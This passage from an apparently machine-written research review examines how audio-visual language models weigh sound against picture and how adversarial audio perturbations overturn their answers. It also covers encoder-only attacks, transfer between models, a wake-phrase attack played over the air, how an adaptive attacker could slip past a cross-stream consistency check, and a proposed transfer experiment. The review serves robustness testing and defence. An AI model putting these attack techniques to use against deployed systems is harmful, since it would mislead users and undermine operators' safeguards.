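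Much of the missing sound was still present inside the model. Selvakumar and colleagues applied the model's output layer directly to the vectors at the audio positions, a technique called the *logit lens*, and read off the most likely word at each position. In the last few layers they found words such as "drill", "engine" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese. These words captured 61.4% of the audio content, compared with 23% for the captions. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because the captions lost marks for invented sounds, while the score for the decoded words measured only how much of the true sound they covered. Other models also showed a gap. MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 75.4% internally and 22.1% in its captions, and VideoLLaMA 2.1 scored 59.9% and 34.1%.

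To find out what kept the sounds out of the captions, the researchers blocked attention from the generated words to the audio or video positions by setting those weights to zero, in nine neighbouring layers at a time. When the model had to describe the sound of a swapped clip, blocking the audio in the final layers lowered its score by up to half. Blocking the video in those layers raised the score by about 50% in relative terms, nearly matching the score for original clips. The picture had been suppressing sounds that the model could otherwise report. When the model described the picture, blocking the unrelated audio made no difference.

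Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from vision-language training. They gave Qwen2.5-VL, the related model without audio input, the same pictures and the text that Qwen2.5-Omni had written so far. When Qwen2.5-Omni's next word described a sound, it was also Qwen2.5-VL's first choice 66.1% of the time and among its top three 85.4% of the time. These figures probably overstate the bias, because the text so far may already reveal what the soundtrack contained, and in the original clips the picture does help predict the sound.

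### Tracing the score of each word

Before a language model writes a word, it gives every candidate a score called a *logit*. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, split this score into contributions from different parts of the input:

$$\ell = C_V + C_A + C_Q + C_G + C_K + E$$

$C_V$ and $C_A$ are the parts of the final score that come from the video and audio positions, $C_Q$ comes from the prompt, and $C_G$ comes from the text already written. $C_K$ collects fixed bias terms and anything before the clip, and $E$ comes directly from the input at the current position. The method holds the attention weights at their values from the actual run, so each attention output is a weighted sum over positions. It traces the final score back through the layers. Over 74,771 generated tokens, the parts added up to the true score with an average error of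 0.11%.

The shares add up exactly to the total, but the size of each depends on a rule for dividing joint effects. Cascone and colleagues varied that rule, and video ranked above audio each time. A more basic limit is that earlier layers can move information from the sound into video positions.

The method was applied to captions that nine models generated for 300 videos. Video contributed more than audio in all nine, but audio contributed relatively more to words that describe a sound, such as "crying", than to words that name its source, such as "baby". In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, video supplied 41% of the score for source words and audio 5%. For sound words, the shares were 26% and 9%.

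The researchers also made 50 swapped clips by exchanging the soundtracks within 25 pairs. The table shows which event the captions mentioned and each stream's average contribution to the words for the event in the picture ("seen") and the event in the soundtrack ("heard"). Contributions are comparable only within a model.

| Model | Captions: seen only / heard only / both / neither | Seen words: video, audio | Heard words: video, audio |
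|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 19 / 2 / 26 / 3 | 8.32, 0.19 | 0.00, 5.90 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1 | 28 / 5 / 11 / 6 | 7.76, 0.22 | −0.49, 7.65 |
| Ola-7B (46 clips) | 13 / 17 / 10 / 6 | 4.91, 0.49 | −0.04, 4.46 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 31 / 2 / 12 / 5 | 28.75, 2.19 | 10.40, 16.94 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B | 39 / 0 / 3 / 8 | 9.88, 0.13 | too few words |

VideoLLaMA2.1 mentioned the heard event in 16 of 50 captions. When it did, audio supported those words about as strongly as video supported the words for the seen event. The analysis covers only words the models wrote, so it can't explain why they left sounds out.

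The same method shows a problem with using silence as a baseline. Silencing the clips lowered audio's contribution to source words in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B by 0.66, but video's contribution rose by 0.69. The total score hardly changed, so a tester looking only at the output would have missed that the model had been using the sound. In both MiniCPM-o models, silence raised the average score of the original words.

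### Why altered sound can still overturn an answer

Hussain and colleagues reduced VideoLLaMA2's accuracy to a few percent by adding a sound. This can happen even if the picture dominates, because dominance is an average over ordinary sounds and an attacker searches for unusual ones. VideoLLaMA2 is also easier to distract than some other models. In Chen and colleagues' test, it lost 20 points on questions about the picture with an unrelated soundtrack, and about 5 with silence.

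The questions' need for sound is unlikely to account for most of the damage done by attacking the audio. The questions come from AVQA, a dataset that is supposed to require both streams, but *Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered about 76% of the dataset's questions correctly, twice in a row, from a single frame without sound. The attack turned about 92 of every 100 answers from right to wrong. If the 76% figure applies to the same questions, GPT-4o could answer at least 68 of those 92 from one frame. That count may be too high for VideoLLaMA2, because some of GPT-4o's answers were presumably lucky guesses and VideoLLaMA2 may be worse at using a single frame.

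Results on Music-AVQA point the same way. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) silenced the soundtracks for VideoLLaMA2.1. Accuracy changed by half a point on questions that involve counting what is visible, and not at all on questions about visual location. An encoder attack trained on Music-AVQA nevertheless succeeded on most of the answers that VideoLLaMA2 had got right there. (That test also included questions about the sound.)

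A second explanation is that the attack draws attention to the audio. Hussain and colleagues measured the average attention to audio and video tokens:

| Attack objective | VideoLLaMA2, audio | VideoLLaMA2, video | Qwen2.5-Omni, audio | Qwen2.5-Omni, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 9.01 | 15.50 | 13.01 | 39.04 |
| Output likelihood | 9.55 | 14.94 | 12.96 | 31.86 |
| Encoder | 13.55 | 13.96 | 13.03 | 35.00 |
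| Hidden state | 13.55 | 14.43 | 13.04 | 34.51 |
| Audio attention | 21.49 | 13.85 | 12.88 | 32.73 |
| Combined | 29.23 | 13.30 | 13.17 | 34.34 |

The combined attack, which was the most successful, more than tripled VideoLLaMA2's attention to audio. Hussain and colleagues take this as support for the attention explanation, but the other rows don't fit it well. The encoder and hidden-state attacks produced the same audio attention, 13.55, yet succeeded 89% and 15% of the time on AVQA. The encoder attack was somewhat louder, with about 1.7 times the noise energy, but that seems too little to explain such a difference. The audio-attention attack raised attention much further than the encoder attack and succeeded less often. (The paper describes these figures both as attention weights and as the raw scores from which a model computes the weights, so they can't be converted into shares.)

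Attention also doesn't reliably show what a model uses. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, found that attention to video in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B jumps at layer 31 because of a few tokens that attract attention without passing on useful information. Preventing the text from attending to either stream from that layer onwards barely changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions (42.5%, compared with 42.2% without the block). By then, the model had already copied what it needed into the question's tokens. Selvakumar and colleagues, by contrast, found that sound and picture enter the output in the final layers. The task may explain the difference, since a model has to keep using the clip to write a long caption but not to choose a letter.

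Altered sound could also supply strong false evidence. The swapped clips show that audio can support a word as strongly as video does, at least in VideoLLaMA2.1. An attacker would then only need a sound whose vectors support wrong answers strongly enough to outweigh the picture. This would explain why the encoder attack succeeds, since it changes what the audio vectors contain but raises attention only moderately. It explains less well how one fixed sound can push accuracy far below chance.

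Finally, the corrupted audio tokens could disturb how the model reads the video. Each position draws only on earlier ones, so whether this can happen at the video positions depends on the order of the tokens. Qwen2.5-Omni alternates video and audio in short time windows, so altered sound can change the video vectors that follow it. In a model that places all the video first, altered sound can't change those vectors, and any disturbance has to occur in the question and answer tokens. Even uncorrupted sound can interfere with vision. Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, asked eight open omni-modal models questions containing a false detail about a film clip. Removing the sound raised the rejection rate for false visual details by 5 to 6 points in three of the eight, including Qwen2.5-Omni.

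Three experiments on the attacked clips could help distinguish these explanations: replacing the altered sound with silence, rerunning the altered clip with the attention weights from the clean run, and applying Cascone and colleagues' decomposition to the clean and attacked runs. For each explanation, the table gives the results to expect if it alone were correct.

| Explanation | Silence instead of the attack | Clean attention weights restored | Change in the correct answer's lead |
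|---|---|---|---|
| The questions need sound | Accuracy falls about as far | Little recovery | Audio's support disappears |
| Attention moves to the audio | Accuracy stays high | Answers recover | Audio gains weight at video's expense |
| The audio gives false evidence | Accuracy stays high | Little recovery | Audio turns against the answer, video stays the same |
| The audio disturbs the reading of video | Accuracy stays high | Partial recovery at most | Video's support falls |

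In a model that alternates audio and video in its input, testers can also put the clean run's vectors back at the video positions while leaving the altered audio in place. If the answers recover, the damage passed through the video representation. Testers should repeat these tests on questions that one frame can't answer, because several causes may operate together.

### What to expect from attacks on the picture

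The explanations lead to different predictions about an attack on the video alone. If the damage comes from losing a stream that the question needs, a video attack should do the most harm on questions about visible things and little on questions about speech. If it comes from captured attention, a video attack starts with an advantage, because VideoLLaMA2 already gives video more attention than audio on clean clips. False evidence should also have more effect in the dominant stream. On the original clips in the swap experiment, video contributed 5.51 to VideoLLaMA2.1's event words and audio contributed 2.50, so a successful video attack would remove the larger support as well as add support for something else.

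If disturbance is the cause, token order matters again. When all the video comes first, an attack on the picture can also change the audio vectors and could damage both representations, but altered sound can't change the video vectors. Alternating the streams would remove most of this asymmetry.

These results suggest that vision-heavy omni-modal models are at least as vulnerable to changes in the picture as to changes in the sound, but they don't establish how small a visual change would be enough. In fusion networks, the more vulnerable stream varied from one trained network to another. Tests of video attacks should include questions about the sound, because the pictures in Ma and Lin's test shifted the answers to such questions about as much as the sounds did.

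### Comparing the audio-only, video-only and joint answers

Hussain and colleagues propose monitoring whether the streams agree as a defence, but they did not test it. The obvious version runs the model three times, with the sound alone, the picture alone and both, and raises an alarm if the answers differ. How well it works depends on how the attack works. Let $a$ and $v$ be the correct answer's lead over a given wrong answer with the sound alone and with the picture alone. Leaving aside what the question's wording contributes, the lead with both is

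$$m = a + v + \psi$$

where $\psi$ is the part that arises only when the model processes the streams together. Suppose the picture alone gives the correct answer, so $v>0$, and the attacker can't change it. To go unnoticed, the attacker has to keep the audio-only answer correct too, which requires $a>0$, and still make $m$ negative. That is possible only if

$$\psi < -(a+v)$$

An attack can do this by disturbing how the model reads video, since that may leave the audio-only answer intact. An attack that only supplies false evidence would also make the audio-only answer wrong and trigger the alarm. Captured attention is an intermediate case. It appears as a change in $\psi$, but the extra weight on the audio does little harm while the audio still supports the correct answer. An adaptive attacker would therefore add a loss term that penalizes a wrong audio-only answer. If attacks still succeeded,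 the check would offer little protection.

The check also raises false alarms when a question needs both streams, or when a clean clip contains an off-screen siren. Suppose the answers differ on 30% of clean clips and one clip in a thousand is attacked. Even if the check detected every attack, it would raise about 300 false alarms for each real attack. *XModBench* (2025), which tests whether models answer consistently when the same content arrives as sound, picture or text, could help estimate the rate of disagreement on clean material.

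A system that detects corruption but can't tell which stream is corrupt could always fall back on the video, and on some benchmarks this would reduce accuracy very little. In *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding* (2026), the model OmniVinci scored 44.3% on DAVE, an audio-visual test, and 41.6% without the audio. But a system that always relies on the video makes no use of the audio, and it would have no protection against an attack on the video.

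Omni-modal models do badly when asked directly whether sound and picture match. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 49.6% on the yes-or-no matching questions in AVHBench, a test for invented sights and sounds, and their fine-tuning didn't change that. *MADBench* (2026), a test for fake audio, also found omni-modal models near chance at judging whether the sound fitted the scene. Frozen audio-visual encoders made better use of the video, so a separate encoder such as CAV-MAE might be a better detector, although it would also need testing against adaptive attacks.

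Another option is to look for the conflict in the model's internal vectors. Nguyen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these vectors to detect questions with false details. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the classifier was right 86.0% of the time on visual details, although the model itself rejected only 16.0% of the false ones. A classifier that used only the wording of the questions reached 73.4%, so the internal signal is weaker than it first appears. The method was also trained on conflicts between a question and a clip, and might not carry over to conflicts between sound and picture. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the three-way comparison by checking whether a model's combined prediction fits its text-only and image-only predictions. Its system detects harmful combinations of text and images, so the results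 don't show how well the approach would work on altered soundtracks.

Training can also reduce the influence of the stream that a question doesn't ask about. Ma and Lin trained a model on all four combinations of their paired clips, using the sound's answer for sound questions and the picture's answer for picture questions. On new questions about sound, the Shortcut Index fell from 0.56 to 0.22. On picture questions, the average effect of the sound fell from 1.28 to almost zero. Training with one stream missing, or training the model to report mismatches, left the index about twice as high as the full method. Ma and Lin used only ordinary sounds and pictures, so a computed perturbation might still restore the influence.

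## Whether attacks built on audio-only models reach audio-visual systems

A perturbation computed on an audio encoder can change an audio-visual model's answers if the model contains that same encoder. The evidence that such attacks work on models with a related or unrelated encoder is much weaker, because those experiments either included no video or started with attacks that barely worked on the model they were computed on. Transfer matters most for an attacker who can download a speech recogniser but has no access to the audio-visual system's weights.

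"Transfer" also has several meanings in this literature. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) learned a 3.2-second sound that stops Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes sound and text but no video, from responding. When they placed the sound before the test recordings, the model returned nothing for 99.9% of them. They call the attack transferable because it also worked on other English recordings (at least 96.7%), on German ones (74.0%) and with other written instructions. All of these tests used the model whose weights produced the attack, so they show that the attack is universal, meaning it works across inputs, but not that it works on other models. In a video, adding the sound at the start would also delay the rest of the soundtrack relative to the picture, which might weaken the attack or itself impair the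 model's output.

### When the system contains the attacked encoder

Most omni-modal models pass the sound through a separate encoder $f$ before anything else uses it. Let $M(x_a,x_v,q)$ be the model's answer to question $q$ about sound $x_a$ and frames $x_v$, and let $x_b$ be some other recording, such as a siren. Then

$$f(x_a+\delta)=f(x_b)\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; M(x_a+\delta,\,x_v,\,q)=M(x_b,\,x_v,\,q)$$

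Suppose an attacker alters a recording of a barking dog so that the audio encoder gives it exactly the same output as a siren. This has the same effect as swapping the soundtrack, and the attacker needs neither the language model nor the video to do it. Results from soundtrack swaps therefore give a rough estimate of what a targeted attack on the encoder could do. In Chen and colleagues' swap test, for example, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on questions about the picture fell by about nine points. An untargeted attack can do more damage, because it can produce vectors that no ordinary sound would.

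The encoder attack by Hussain and colleagues comes closest to showing that attacks built on audio-only models reach audio-visual systems. Its loss compares the clean and altered sound after each has passed through VideoLLaMA2's audio encoder (BEATs) and the projection layer that follows. The loss doesn't use the video frames, question, answer or language model, but the perturbation still overturned 89% of the model's correct AVQA answers with the video unchanged. However, the perturbation was loud. The attacker also needed a small part of the complete system, because the projection layer belongs to VideoLLaMA2. An attack on BEATs alone would probably also work, since a large change in the projection layer's input usually changes its output, but Hussain and colleagues didn't try it.

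An attacker who has only the public BEATs weights would also need them to match the weights inside VideoLLaMA2. *VideoLLaMA 2* (2024) describes starting from a public BEATs checkpoint, training the audio branch alone, then training on audio and video together. The *VideoLLaMA 2* model card lists the same checkpoint as the released model's audio encoder. Training may still have changed the weights, which a tester can check by subtracting one set from the other.

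If the weights differ, the tester can measure how much of the attack survives. Let $f$ be the public encoder and $f'$ the one inside the system. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert f'(x+\delta)-f'(x)\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert-\lVert f'(x+\delta)-f(x+\delta)\rVert-\lVert f'(x)-f(x)\rVert$$

The left side is how far the perturbation moves the features inside the system. It must be positive if the perturbation moves the public encoder's features by more than the sum of the differences between the two encoders' features on the clean sound and on the altered sound. The attack may still work if this condition fails, because training can shift all the features together. The features can also move without changing the system's answer.

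Two studies attacked only the encoder of Qwen2-Audio, which comes from Whisper-large-v3. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* presents a targeted attack. The attacker synthesises a spoken command, encodes it, and learns a single perturbation that makes every frame of the encoder's output point in the same direction as the corresponding frame of the encoded command. The perturbation can change each audio sample by up to 0.02, or about 655 on the 16-bit scale, so it may well be audible.

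Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, instead pushed the encoder's output as far as possible from its clean value and compared the result with random noise. The table gives the word error rate against the model's own transcript of the clean recording. The last column counts transcripts to which the model assigned a lower probability than it did to 99% of its clean ones.

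| Limit per sample | Added noise | Word error rate | Unusually unlikely transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Random | 21% | 5.7% |
| 0.01 | Computed | 28% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | Random | 21% | 17.2% |
| 0.1 | Computed | 55% | 62.8% |

At the smaller limit, random noise caused most of the same errors as the attack, so a study without this control would have greatly overstated the attack's effect. Even at the larger limit, noise accounted for over a third of the word error rate.

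Sadasivan and colleagues also computed a targeted perturbation on the whole model, played it from a laptop and recorded it on a phone. When the optimisation included random time shifts, added noise and blanked-out frequency bands, the recording made the model say the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" in all ten outputs, but in none when the blanking was left out. Compressing the recording with EnCodec, a neural audio codec, stopped the attack at every setting they tried. Ordinary video files use other codecs, so a tester should save the altered soundtrack in the format the target system accepts and run the attack on the saved file.

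Neither study tested a second model with the same encoder. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* argues that such attacks could affect many models because encoders are widely reused. This is plausible, but the paper's experiments don't test it. Torp and colleagues' results give reason for caution, because some captioning systems that contained an attacked encoder with unchanged weights were much less affected than others.

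### When the system contains a related encoder

The strongest evidence of transfer between audio models comes from speech recognition. *Watch What You Pretrain For* altered 85 short recordings to make recognisers output a different sentence, chosen in advance. The attack minimises the combined loss of two source models, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, for 10,000 steps and keeps the version that works best on a third model, Data2Vec. It also leaves *dropout* on, which randomly switches off parts of the source models at each step to keep the perturbation from relying on their finest details.

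The altered recordings had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. In the table, the targeted score is 100% minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence. The untargeted score is the word error rate against the correct sentence, capped at 100%.

| Target recogniser | Unlabelled speech used in pretraining | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, extra large | Libri-Light, as for the sources | 80.9% | 100% |
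| Data2Vec, large | LibriSpeech | 66% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2, large | LibriSpeech | 50.7% | 100% |
| WavLM, base | Libri-Light and two other collections | 21.7% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2, large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 100% |
| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% | 63.3% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6.5% | 90.6% |

The pretrained recognisers were the most vulnerable. To test whether pretraining was the cause, the study compared Wav2Vec2 models with similar accuracy on clean speech. One was pretrained and then fine-tuned on 10 hours of labelled speech, and had a word error rate of 11.1%. Another was trained without pretraining on 960 hours of labelled speech, and had a word error rate of 11.3%. Perturbations made using a larger pretrained Wav2Vec2 produced transcripts that matched the attacker's target sentence at 42.7% on the pretrained model and 7.2% on the other. The match is measured in characters,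 and two unrelated sentences already match at about 15% to 20%, so the attack failed on the model without pretraining.

*Watch What You Pretrain For* argues that targeted attacks transfer only between models that share many features, and that self-supervised training encourages this sharing. Pretraining can therefore improve a model's accuracy while making it more vulnerable to perturbations built on other models. Similar training data also seems to matter, because the targeted score fell to about 20% for the models pretrained on Common Voice or a broader mixture.

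*Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) found weaker transfer with a different attack. A trained generator takes the start of an utterance and a language model's prediction of the next words, and produces a perturbation for a three-second stretch that follows. The perturbation budget is 20 dB, looser than the 30 dB in the other study. The table gives word error rates for different amounts of preceding speech when the generator acts without delay. Both recognisers have an error rate of about 2% on clean speech.

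| Speech heard first | Wav2Vec2 attack on Wav2Vec2 | Wav2Vec2 attack on HuBERT | HuBERT attack on HuBERT | HuBERT attack on Wav2Vec2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 35.6% | 19.1% | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| 2 seconds | 32.7% | 19.0% | 25.2% | 3.9% |
| 3 seconds | 22.7% | 11.6% | 14.6% | 7.4% |
| 4 seconds | 20.6% | 9.1% | 15.0% | 6.7% |

Wav2Vec2 was the better source of perturbations here. *Hearing the Unspoken* suggests that its contrastive training makes the weak directions in its features more general. But in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, HuBERT was the better source. Its perturbations scored 71.8% on a Wav2Vec2 pretrained on the same data, while Wav2Vec2's scored 49.3% on HuBERT. The best source probably depends on the attack, so it makes sense to test with both.

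The attacks in *Hearing the Unspoken* had almost no effect on Whisper-small. Four variants each left the word error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of its clean value of 4%. The paper offers three reasons. Whisper uses earlier words as context for each new word, and that context can override a damaged stretch of sound. It was trained on 680,000 hours of labelled audio. It also takes a spectrogram as input, whereas Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT take the raw waveform. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

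### What this predicts for HuBERT and AV-HuBERT

HuBERT is the obvious audio-only model to use for building attacks on AV-HuBERT, which extends HuBERT's training method to video. But the recogniser that Shi, Hsu and Mohamed built from AV-HuBERT resembles HuBERT in only one of the three respects.

| Property | HuBERT recogniser | Whisper | AV-HuBERT recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound input | Raw waveform | Spectrogram | Spectral features |
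| Main training | Predicting clusters of masked frames | Labelled speech | Predicting clusters of masked frames |
| Output | Letters for each frame | One word piece after another | One word piece after another |

Perturbations crafted on HuBERT should have little effect on AV-HuBERT if Whisper's resistance comes from its input or decoder, but should degrade it substantially if the resistance comes from Whisper's training.

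A short calculation shows how a spectral input could weaken an attack. AV-HuBERT receives the logarithm of the sound's energy in a small number of frequency bands. Suppose that in one band and frame, the perturbation's amplitude is a fraction $r$ of the sound's. The log energy $\log E$ then changes by an amount in the range

$$2\ln(1-r)\;\le\;\Delta\log E\;\le\;2\ln(1+r)\qquad (r<1)$$

At 30 dB, $r$ is about 0.03 and the change is at most about 0.06, or roughly 6% in energy. A perturbation that depends on the waveform's exact timing could lose much of its effect here. But in pauses and in bands where the speech is weak, $r$ can be far above 1, so a perturbation that is faint overall can still change those parts of the spectrum a lot.

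*Watch What You Pretrain For* also reports results suggesting that input type doesn't fully explain the failure against Whisper. Speech2Text takes spectral features, as Whisper does, yet perturbations from two waveform models raised its word error rate from 3.5% to 63.3%. That attack used a tenth of the relative noise energy of the attack on Whisper, but it optimised a separate perturbation for each recording, with full knowledge of that recording. The failure may therefore be due as much to the generator as to Whisper. If so, perturbations from HuBERT might disrupt AV-HuBERT's transcripts but be unable to make it output a chosen sentence.

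A perturbation could disturb AV-HuBERT's audio features without changing the transcript, because the model also uses lip video. The test should therefore run the same altered sound with the matching lip video and again with the video features set to zero. If the error rate rises only without the video, the perturbation transfers and the video protects the transcript. If it rises in neither condition, the perturbation doesn't transfer.

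### When the encoders are unrelated

Hussain and colleagues tested whether perturbations learned on one omni-modal model work on another. VideoLLaMA2 uses the BEATs encoder, while the two Qwen models use encoders with the same general design as Whisper. The table gives the output-likelihood attack's success rates in percent.

| Learned on | Tested on VideoLLaMA2 | Tested on Qwen2.5-Omni | Tested on Qwen3-Omni |
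|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 10.27 | 4.61 | 3.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.97 | 5.10 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.80 | 3.80 | 4.40 |

They conclude that transfer is limited, and Hussain and colleagues repeat this in the abstract of the ACL version. But an attack that succeeds only 4% to 10% of the time on the model it was built on can't show much about transfer. The VideoLLaMA2 perturbation came from the unusually poor run described earlier, and longer runs of the same attack reached 74% to 93%. The encoder and combined attacks were also far stronger, but the paper doesn't report how often they changed the Qwen models' answers.

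A better measure compares the transferred attack both with random noise and with an attack computed on the target itself:

$$R=\frac{A_{s\to t}-N_t}{A_{t\to t}-N_t}$$

Here $A_{s\to t}$ is the success rate on target $t$ of a perturbation learned on source $s$, $A_{t\to t}$ is the success rate of the target's own attack, and $N_t$ is the success rate of random noise at the same loudness. A value of 1 means the transferred attack does as well as the target's own, and 0 means it does no better than noise.

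For the VideoLLaMA2 perturbation on Qwen2.5-Omni, $R$ is 0.90 (4.61/5.10) if random noise never changes an answer, and zero if noise changes 4.61% of answers. Hussain and colleagues didn't test random noise, so their result fits almost complete transfer and no transfer equally well. $R$ is informative only when the target's own attack is much stronger than noise.

The table shows how far the encoder attacks move the features of other encoders, measured by the cosine similarity between clean and altered features. A lower value means a larger effect. PANN, a network that recognises everyday sounds, serves as an outside comparison.

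| Encoder tested | Attack on VideoLLaMA2 | Attack on Qwen2.5-Omni | Attack on Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PANN | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Hussain and colleagues write that the attack on VideoLLaMA2 gave similarities of 0.75 on Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.70 on Qwen3-Omni and 0.62 on PANN, but the first two figures come from the first row of their table and the third comes from the first column. They used PANN only for testing, and it appears only as a row, so the rows must be the tested encoders and the columns the attacked ones. The attack on VideoLLaMA2 therefore gave 0.77 on Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.96 on Qwen3-Omni.

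Read this way, the table gives little evidence about whether attacks transfer to the Qwen models. Their similarities hardly depend on which model the attack was built on, and the attack built on Qwen3-Omni moved that model's features no further than the one built on Qwen2.5-Omni. Perhaps any loud sound would give about the same values. The attack built on VideoLLaMA2 affected PANN more clearly than the other two, possibly because PANN and VideoLLaMA2's BEATs checkpoint were both trained on AudioSet, though a difference in loudness could also explain it.

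### From an audio-visual model to Whisper

Hussain and colleagues also ran the opposite test, using perturbations learned on VideoLLaMA2 to attack Whisper-large-v2 on recorded speech. They conclude that Whisper responds mainly to the size of the distortion. The table lists the attacks from loudest to quietest. The signal-to-noise ratios come from the video soundtracks, but each perturbation is a fixed signal, so the differences in loudness should be roughly the same on speech.

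| Attack objective | SI-SNR (dB) | Rise in Whisper's word error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Output likelihood | −11.48 | 97.2 |
| Combined | −6.23 | 49.1 |
| Encoder | −1.77 | 95.9 |
| Vision attention | −1.02 | 10.0 |
| Random attention | 0.05 | 6.2 |
| Audio attention | 0.33 | 4.7 |
| Hidden state | 0.56 | 3.6 |

Loudness can't fully explain the differences in damage. The encoder perturbation has about 19% more energy than the vision-attention one but did nearly ten times as much damage. The combined perturbation has 2.8 times the energy of the encoder perturbation but did about half as much damage. LPIPS, the paper's other measure of distortion, doesn't explain the differences either. The scores are 0.08 for the encoder attack, 0.07 for the vision-attention attack and 0.14 for the combined attack.

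The encoder perturbation may therefore exploit a weakness that BEATs and Whisper share, despite their different training. Or it may simply concentrate its energy at the frequencies that matter for speech. Playing it backwards, the control suggested earlier, would help distinguish these explanations. If the reversed version did much less damage, that would show that the learned pattern matters.

This result doesn't show whether attacks built on audio-only models reach audio-visual systems, because Whisper has no visual input to compensate for perturbed audio, and transfer in one direction doesn't imply transfer in the other. Qwen2.5-Omni's audio encoder started from Whisper's, so as a next step a tester could apply the same perturbation to Qwen2.5-Omni without further optimisation and count the wrong answers.

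### The missing experiment

None of these studies learns a perturbation on a separate audio-only model and then tests it on a system that also receives video. A suitable pair of public models exists for each kind of relationship.

| Audio-only source | Audio-visual target | Relationship of the audio encoders |
|---|---|---|
| BEATs | VideoLLaMA2 | Same starting weights, possibly unchanged |
| Whisper encoder | Qwen2.5-Omni | Same starting weights, changed by further training |
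| HuBERT | AV-HuBERT recogniser | Similar training, different input |
| PANN | Qwen3-Omni | Unrelated |

The tester should run every source against every target, because the pairs that aren't closely related show whether a close relationship between source and target matters. Talking-face clips suit all four targets, since the omni-modal models can transcribe speech too. A second set, made up of everyday clips with questions about both the sound and the picture, would cover the omni-modal models' more usual tasks.

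Testers should run each altered soundtrack with its matching video, with no video, and with video from another clip. Mismatched video may lower accuracy by itself, so they should compare each attacked score with the clean-sound score in the same video condition. If the attack lowers accuracy without video but not with the matching video, the matching video makes the model more robust to the attack. If video from another clip helps equally well, the model is probably just giving the sound less weight whenever it receives frames.

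For each clip, the tester should scale every perturbation to the same signal-to-noise ratio, at levels of 10, 20 and 30 dB, and run random noise and the reversed perturbation at the same levels. Each source attack should first succeed on its own model, with enough steps that more would add little. A white-box attack on each target then gives the $A_{t\to t}$ used to compute the ratio $R$.

The source perturbations would take fairly little compute. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, 1,000 steps took about two minutes on one workstation GPU, so the full 30,000 would take about an hour. Four sources at three loudness levels would need about 12 hours if the other encoders ran at a similar speed. Testing would take longer because there are 144 combinations of source, target, video condition and loudness, not counting the controls. The white-box attacks on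 the complete targets would probably take the most compute, since Hussain and colleagues needed 20 to 25 GPU hours for each of theirs.
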